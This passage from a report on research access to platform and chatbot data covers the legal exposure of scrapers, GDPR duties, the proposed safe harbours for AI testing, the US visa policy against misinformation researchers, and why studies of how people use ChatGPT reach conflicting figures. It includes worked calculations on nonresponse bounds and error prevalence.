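The second reason is that a team might face a claim if it published code designed to get past SearchGuard so that others could repeat its audit, even if it charged nothing. The judge in Google's case rejected SerpApi's argument that only selling a tool for bypassing a lock is illegal, and held that making or providing one is enough.

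Third, AI-written text may fall outside Section 1201. US copyright requires a human author, so a summary that a machine wrote alone has no copyright for a digital lock to protect. But a saved results page usually also contains snippets and pictures made by people, so Section 1201 may still apply to the page.

Ordinary copyright law applies to those snippets and pictures even where no technical lock protects them. US researchers can often rely on fair use, which courts judge case by case. The EU has a clearer rule, which lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. A contract cannot take that right away. The rule helps a university that builds a collection of web pages, but probably not a newspaper that does the same.

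### Researchers' duties under the GDPR

In the EU, a public post is still personal data if it relates to an identifiable person. A team collecting posts in which people ask Grok about their health would therefore have duties under the GDPR. So would an American team that monitored the behaviour of people in the EU.

The team needs a legal basis for collecting the data, as it does for donated conversations. Public universities often rely on a task in the public interest, and other organisations on a legitimate interest that they have weighed against the rights of the people concerned. The rules are stricter for sensitive subjects such as health. They may allow the team to use a post because its author clearly made the information public, but this exception doesn't cover what the author wrote about a sick relative. National law may also allow research on sensitive data, with safeguards.

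Researchers who get personal data from a source other than the people it describes normally have to tell those people within a month. They can skip individual notices if sending them would take disproportionate effort, as it would for 100,000 strangers, but they still have to protect people's interests, for example by publishing a notice about the project. They must also collect no more data than they need and replace names with codes where the research allows it. If the project is likely to pose a high risk to people, they have to assess that risk before they start.

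In 2018, the nonprofit EU DisinfoLab studied tweets about a French political scandal and classified some of the accounts by political leaning. To answer critics of its methods, it published raw data on about 55,000 accounts. In 2022, Belgium's data protection authority fined the organisation €2,700 and one researcher personally €1,200, far below the legal maximum of €20 million or more. Releasing labels but not the text, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did with donated conversations, carries less risk.

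### The companies' case for restrictions

Companies have good reasons to limit automated collection. The best-known misuse of Facebook data began with an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, whose personality quiz collected information on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never taken it. He passed data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A company can't tell from a researcher's university affiliation how the data will be used later.

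Scraped copies also remain after users delete the originals. The court in the Reddit case gave weight to this because people use Reddit to discuss addiction, trauma and fertility, and may speak more freely if they can later delete what they wrote.

The security and commercial arguments are strongest against large resellers. Google complained that it had to answer billions of automated queries, and had said that query volume rose by as much as 25,000 percent over two years. Reddit argued that Perplexity had no reason to pay for a licence while it could get the same content through SerpApi. A study the size of Pew's would add less than 0.01 percent to a billion queries and would not compete with anyone's product. Companies could therefore make an exception for small, non-commercial studies and keep most of their protection.

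Companies can also restrict access without taking legal action. In September 2025, Google removed an option to show 100 search results at once, so scrapers now need ten requests to collect what they used to get with one. This raises costs for researchers as well as resellers.

### Safe harbours for good-faith research

In March 2024, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that AI companies make two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would agree not to sue people who test its system in good faith and follow rules on privacy and reporting flaws. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would agree not to suspend their accounts for the testing. The researchers also suggested that companies let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies, and give researchers a way to appeal against suspensions. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

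Several companies already offered legal protection to people who looked for security bugs. OpenAI's protection also covered academic research on model safety, although its exact scope was unclear. Some companies reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes the protection less reliable when a researcher needs it. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt.

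In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against a Section 1201 exemption for research on bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI, largely because the obstacles researchers described came from terms of service and account suspensions rather than Section 1201. This reasoning is a good argument for the technical safe harbour, which deals with suspensions directly.

Both promises mainly protect research on a model's outputs. They would not give a researcher any usage data, and they bind only the company that makes them. Reddit could still sue over its posts, and a regulator could still enforce the GDPR. Nicholas proposes that lawmakers protect researchers who build scrapers and similar tools that let users share their own conversations, even if the company has not authorised the tools. Such a law would have covered much of what the NYU and AlgorithmWatch projects did, but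 it would still have to address other people who appear in the data.

### The US visa policy

Researchers who are not US citizens risk visa restrictions regardless of how they collect data. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners "responsible for, or complicit in" the censorship of Americans. In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes how the policy expanded. The internal memo behind it listed acts such as threatening people with arrest or fining platforms. In December 2025, a cable reportedly told consular officers to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or countering misinformation, and to look for grounds to refuse those who had.

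Later that month, Rubio barred five people from the country: a former European commissioner and four leaders of nonprofits that study or oppose online abuse and disinformation. One of the four, Imran Ahmed, runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had sued. Ahmed was living in the United States as a permanent resident, and Rubio declared him deportable. The government's published reasons for acting against the five included a petition for researchers' access to platform data.

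The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued on 9 March 2026. It formed in 2022 after Meta demanded that two NYU researchers abandon their study. It told the court that members had narrowed their research, stopped travelling and asked for their names to be removed from its website. The coalition had suspended its US events and shelved workshops on data access.

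The government argued that the policy was a narrow visa measure against people who help foreign governments censor Americans. It said that the deportation decision was separate and individual, and that the coalition's losses came from its members' own choices. It also argued that courts should defer to it on immigration and foreign policy. Its lawyer said that someone who merely argued for content moderation and had no connection to a foreign government had nothing to fear.

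On 14 July 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in the United States. But the government had not linked any of the four nonprofit leaders to such power, and at the hearing it could not explain how its own description of the policy applied to them. He concluded that the policy probably violates the First Amendment because it penalises only one side of a public debate, the people who want more moderation.

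The government opposed the coalition's later request to clarify the order. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* lists a 4 November ruling that granted the request and confirmed that the suspension covers a disputed "paragraph 8".

The cable's categories don't mention AI, but they include work against misinformation, which could easily cover a foreign researcher's tests of whether chatbots mislead voters. The suspension should reduce that risk for now, but it doesn't settle the cases of the five people, and the government can still refuse or remove individuals on grounds unrelated to protected speech. Boasberg also declined to order special protection against retaliation for people who took part in the lawsuit, saying the coalition could ask again if a concrete threat appeared. A researcher on a temporary visa may therefore still decide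 not to put their name on an audit.

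## Where the kinds of evidence agree and conflict

OpenAI, data donation studies, analysts of the public WildChat logs and survey firms have all measured what people use ChatGPT or similar chatbots for. Their figures sometimes differ by a factor of ten.

Economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard wrote OpenAI's general study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from personal accounts between May 2024 and June 2025 and picked one message from each. An AI model assigned each message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages for context. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, whose paper has the same main title, applied those topics to conversations donated in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. According to Willison in *What do people really ask chatbots?*, two Washington Post journalists sorted 458 queries from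 WildChat. Pew Research Center asked American adults about chatbots in general.

| Source | What it counts | Work | Writing | Coding | Emotional use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's general study | Messages worldwide | 27% (June 2025) | 24% (July 2025) | 4.2% (whole period) | 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Donated conversations, 2022–2026 | 20.8% | 21.5% | 7.6% in India, the highest of the four countries | About 9% "expressing" by the end, after correction |
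| Washington Post | WildChat queries | 15% | 21%, creative writing and role play only | 7% | No separate figure |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | 38% of workers | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | 20% of chatbot users |

OpenAI's study counts messages and the donation study counts conversations, but OpenAI's results are still close to shares of conversations. Chatterji and colleagues picked one message per conversation, so a 50-message conversation has no more weight than a two-message one. They then adjusted for the number of messages sent each day, but apparently not for the length of each conversation.

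### Work in India

The hardest gap to explain is in the share of Indian use that is for work. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) puts it at around 35 percent of messages in late 2025, but it was 18.5 percent in the donated Indian conversations.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compare their figure with OpenAI's global 27 percent and suggest that their donors were younger and more often students. But age explains little of the gap with OpenAI's Indian figure. About half of the Indian donors were 18 to 25, and users aged 18 to 24 send just under half of the Indian messages in OpenAI's data. Correcting for gender would widen the gap. Men made up 77 percent of the Indian donors but, judging by first names, a little under 60 percent of OpenAI's Indian users, and men's donated conversations were slightly more often about work.

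Occupation is a better explanation, because the donors came from a website for paid online tasks and few had salaried office jobs. Differences between the classifiers may also contribute. The one used for the donated conversations has a separate category for coursework, while OpenAI's only labels whether a message is likely to be part of someone's work, so it may well count a student's programming exercise as work. Coursework made up about 20 percent of the Indian conversations. If OpenAI's classifier counted half of it as work, the share of the donors' conversations classified as work would rise from 18.5 to 28.5 percent.

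The trends also differ. In OpenAI's data, work was the main use in India until early 2025 and then declined, while in the donated conversations the balance between work and other uses had barely changed since mid-2024. A constant difference in users' occupations or in the definition of work can't explain that. Office workers may have moved to company accounts, which OpenAI's figures exclude. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) notes that people who used personal accounts for work often persuaded their employers to pay for business ones. Gig workers and students would have had less reason to switch.

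Worldwide, work messages fell from 47 to 27 percent of all messages on personal accounts between June 2024 and June 2025, but their number rose from 213 million to 716 million a day.

Small differences between OpenAI's publications are also hard to interpret. The India report gives a global work share of about 30 percent for late 2025, compared with 27 percent for June in the general study, although Axios describes a steady decline through December. The two OpenAI publications use different samples, so the 3-point difference is not good evidence of a rise.

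### Writing and coding

Writing fell from 36 percent of messages in July 2024 to 24 percent a year later, so a comparison of the two studies has to cover the same months. OpenAI's average for its whole study was 28.1 percent, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. The donation study's 21.5 percent is an average over more than three years, including the early period, when writing was more common, and the months after OpenAI's study ended.

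WildChat has far more fiction than ordinary ChatGPT use, and differences in categories can't explain this. Writing makes up 28.1 percent of messages in OpenAI's study, and fiction is the smallest of the five kinds of writing, so it can't exceed a fifth of that, or 5.6 percent of messages. Games and role play add 0.4 percent, for a total of at most 6 percent. In the Post's WildChat sample, creative writing and role play make up 21 percent, with a margin of error of about 4 points. WildChat's users are a different group, and they could chat without an account. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) also cites research showing that heavy users dominate WildChat more than they do a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs.

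Two analyses of WildChat give different shares for coding. The Post put the share at 7 percent, with a margin of error of about 2 points. In another version of their paper, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say that WildChat overstates programming by four to seven times relative to a broader sample. Applying that ratio to OpenAI's figure of 4.2 percent would put coding at 17 to 29 percent of WildChat.

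The choice of WildChat records may be part of the reason. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removes 3,099 internet addresses that probably belong to shared networks. These are about 0.1 percent of the addresses in the latest version but account for 677,000 conversations, or 14 percent. The paper also drops everything from September 2024 onwards because activity spiked hugely and much of it was apparently not ordinary conversation. Two teams that clean the data differently could get very different figures for the share of conversations about coding.

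The product matters even more. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35 percent of conversations on Claude's consumer site in February 2026. OpenAI's low figure also leaves out Codex and use through the API.

Teams may apply the same list of topics differently. OpenAI's researchers did not read users' ChatGPT messages, so they checked their classifiers on WildChat. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT: What the Methodology Really Tells Us* points out that the check used only 149 conversations and that the human labellers often disagreed about the topic. Their agreement was 0.46, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Differences in labelling may therefore explain a gap of two or three points between studies, but not one as large as the gap for fiction.

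### Emotional use

The figures for emotional use range from 1.9 to 20 percent, but they conflict less than any of the others because the 20 percent is a share of people and the 1.9 percent is a share of messages. If a fifth of users seek emotional support and do so in a tenth of their conversations, about 2 percent of all conversations will involve emotional support.

Karnam and colleagues found the same kind of gap within a single group, so differences between samples can't explain it. They asked their 300 donors what they used ChatGPT for, and 45 percent mentioned medical advice. Health was the topic of 10.1 percent of those donors' conversations.

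OpenAI's 1.9 percent figure also uses a narrow definition, because each message gets only one topic. A frightened question about a new medicine probably counts as health. In the donated conversations, people often combined feelings with a practical request. Phang and colleagues looked for emotional signs anywhere in a conversation, whatever its main topic, which is a better way to find such cases.

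"Expressing" also has two meanings. OpenAI uses it for any message in which the user asks for neither information nor a task, which could include a simple "thanks", and such messages made up 11 percent of the total on average. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella limited it to sharing emotions, statements or reflections and put the rest under "other". Their corrected figure of 9 percent is close to OpenAI's, but the two measure different things.

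The writer Marc Zao-Sanders ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI in 2025, a well-known claim that conflicts with the usage data. He based his ranking on examples he collected from Reddit, Quora and online articles. Chatterji and colleagues consider those examples unrepresentative, and they are probably right, since people are more likely to post about an AI companion than about a recipe.

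### Meta's 2020 election experiments

Inside and outside studies have also found different effects from changing social media feeds. For three months around the 2020 US election, Meta and a group of academics randomly gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and feelings about the other party did not clearly change. In the browser experiment on X in 2024, by contrast, moving hostile political posts down the feed made people about two degrees warmer towards the other party.

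These results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. The browser extension moved only hostile posts. Facebook's chronological feed reduced uncivil content but increased political content, as well as content from untrustworthy sources, which rose by more than two-thirds. The effects of some of these changes could have cancelled each other out.

The increase in untrustworthy content suggested that Facebook's algorithm normally protects users from misinformation. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had introduced emergency ranking measures around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimated that these measures reduced views of untrustworthy news by about a quarter. The group with the algorithmic feed was therefore using an unusually cautious version of it.

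Guess and colleagues, who included Meta employees, replied that they had warned in their paper that a different algorithm might have produced different results. That is a fair defence of the experiment, which did measure the algorithm in use at the time, but it doesn't justify applying the result to Facebook's algorithm in ordinary months.

A rough calculation shows how much the measures could matter. An increase of two-thirds means that the chronological feed had 1.67 times as much untrustworthy content as the algorithmic one. If the measures cut the algorithmic feed's share by a quarter throughout the study and left the chronological feed unchanged, the ratio without them would have been

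1.67 × 0.75 = 1.25.

The algorithmic feed would still have had less untrustworthy content, but the difference would have shrunk from 67 to 25 percent. The measures were in effect for only part of the study, so the true correction may be smaller. Comparing the two groups before and after the measures began would test this directly.

### What the people who decline could change

In many of these comparisons, nobody knows how the people outside the sample behave. Suppose researchers invite 1,000 users to donate their conversations. 200 agree, and 30 of those donors, or 15 percent, turn to the chatbot for comfort every night. Without further assumptions, the share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 3 percent, if none of the other 800 do the same, to 83 percent, if all of them do.

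In general, if a fraction *r* of the people invited take part and a fraction *q* of participants show the behaviour, the true share lies between

*r* × *q* and *r* × *q* + (1 − *r*).

The economist Charles Manski developed this approach. The range is as wide as the share of invited people who decline, here 80 percentage points, so inviting 100,000 people would not narrow it if only a fifth of them took part. Most published estimates avoid such wide ranges by assuming that people who decline resemble those who take part, at least after weighting.

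A known total can narrow the range without that assumption. Suppose the company discloses that 250 of the 1,000 people use the chatbot every day. Only those 250 can be turning to it every night. If 60 of them are donors, the other 190 are people who declined. At most 30 + 190 = 220 people can then show the behaviour, so the range becomes 3 to 22 percent.

Researchers can also follow up a random sample of the people who declined, perhaps with a larger payment or a single question. If they contact 200 of the 800 who declined, and all 200 answer and 20 report the behaviour, that suggests about 80 cases among the 800. Adding the 30 cases already found among those who took part gives 110 out of 1,000, or 11 percent, with a margin of error of about 3 points. But if only half of the 200 respond, and 10 percent of those report the behaviour, the possible range is 7 to 47 percent before sampling error,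 because the other half remain unknown. A small follow-up that reaches nearly everyone is therefore more informative than a large one that most people ignore.

A linked survey is cheaper but needs an assumption. Suppose that all 1,000 people said whether they use the chatbot for emotional support before the researchers asked for their conversations. Among the donors, 20 percent said yes, and 55 percent of those people show the behaviour in their records. Of the donors who said no, 5 percent show it. Among the people who declined to donate, only 10 percent said yes. If their answers relate to their behaviour in the same way, the share among them is

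0.10 × 0.55 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10 percent,

and the share among all 1,000 is again 11 percent.

The researchers can then test how much the result depends on the assumption. If the true share among people who declined is between 5 and 20 percent (half to twice the predicted 10 percent), the overall share is between 7 and 19 percent. This range shows the uncertainty that the single figure leaves out, and it is still far more useful than 3 to 83 percent.

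OpenAI's figures are incomplete too, because its general study excludes deleted conversations and users who opted out of having their messages used for training, declared an age under 18 or weren't logged in. If these exclusions covered 10 percent of messages and the measured work share were 27 percent, the true share could be anywhere from 24 to 34 percent. OpenAI's range is much narrower than a donation study's because the study covers a far larger share of users. But the study doesn't give the number of excluded messages, so readers can't calculate the actual range.

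### Combining a failure rate with donated conversations

Donated records can show how often people ask about a topic, which is needed to turn a failure rate into prevalence. Suppose testers ask ChatGPT 200 different health questions and doctors find serious errors in 30 of the answers. The failure rate is 15 percent, with a margin of error of about 5 points. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, 10.1 percent of Indian conversations were about health.

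The margin of error for that second figure has to reflect the number of donors. Treating the 88,958 Indian conversations as independent would give a margin of only 0.2 points. The study doesn't report a margin for this share that accounts for the number of donors, but it does report one for the difference between Nigerian women and men in how often they discuss health. If Indian donors vary as much as Nigerian ones, that margin implies one of about 1.5 points for India's 557 donors.

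Multiplying the two figures gives

0.15 × 0.101 = 1.5 percent of conversations.

The relative margins are 33 percent for the failure rate (4.9/15) and 15 percent for the frequency (1.5/10.1). For independent estimates, the relative margin of the product is approximately

√(0.33² + 0.15²) = 36 percent.

Serious errors would therefore affect between 1.0 and 2.1 percent of the conversations. Most of the uncertainty comes from the test. Even an unlimited number of donors would reduce the relative margin only from 36 to 33 percent, so the team should spend its money on more test questions.

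This interval accounts only for chance. If ordinary users discuss health half as often as donors do, the estimate falls to 0.8 percent, outside the interval. The estimate also depends on how a health conversation is defined. The 10.1 percent figure combines several groups of conversations, and using only the largest, at 8.0 percent, would give an estimate of 1.2 percent. The calculation also treats each conversation as one question that resembles the test questions, but conversations with several health questions have more chances to include an error.

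For elections, the definition of a relevant conversation affects the estimate far more than sampling error does. In a test before the 2026 midterms, about one in ten of ChatGPT's answers about how to vote was wrong or outdated. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* classifies 3.3 to 3.9 percent of conversations in WildChat and LMSYS, another public collection of chatbot logs, as political. If one in ten of those conversations contained a wrong or outdated answer, they would make up about 0.36 percent of all conversations. Anthropic's narrower category, elections and voting, covered 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude, and the same calculation would give 0.05 percent. The first estimate is seven times the second, and both are probably too high, because most conversations in either category are unlikely to be about how to vote.

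*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) combines published figures in a similar way. It uses OpenAI's data on one kind of conversation, including how often ChatGPT responds badly, to represent all chatbots. By the paper's own account, this became riskier as OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80 to around 60 percent. If bad responses were twice as common on other services, the true overall rate would be 1.2 times OpenAI's at an 80 percent share (0.8 + 0.2 × 2) and 1.4 times at 60 percent (0.6 + 0.4 × 2).

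### Which disagreements more data would settle

Researchers could resolve several of these disagreements with existing data. OpenAI's work classifier is public, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could run it on their Indian conversations to find out how much of the gap comes from coursework. They have also released the month and topic of each donated conversation, and *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides OpenAI's later figures for anyone to reuse. Outsiders can therefore compare writing and coding in the two datasets over the same months.

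Chatterji and colleagues published their classifier's labels for 100,000 WildChat messages. Anyone can use these labels to compare WildChat with ChatGPT using the same definitions, which would show whether coding's share of WildChat is closer to 7 or 29 percent.

To find out whether occupation explains the rest of the gap in India, researchers would need either data donated by Indian office workers or a breakdown by occupation from OpenAI.

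Whether a frightened question about a medicine counts as emotional use, or a student's programming exercise counts as work, is a matter of definition that cannot be settled with more data. Researchers can show how much the definition matters by publishing results for the same conversations under a narrow and a broad one. A regulator worried about dependence on chatbots might need the number of people who seek comfort from them every night, while a designer of safety warnings might need every conversation in which someone sounds distressed.
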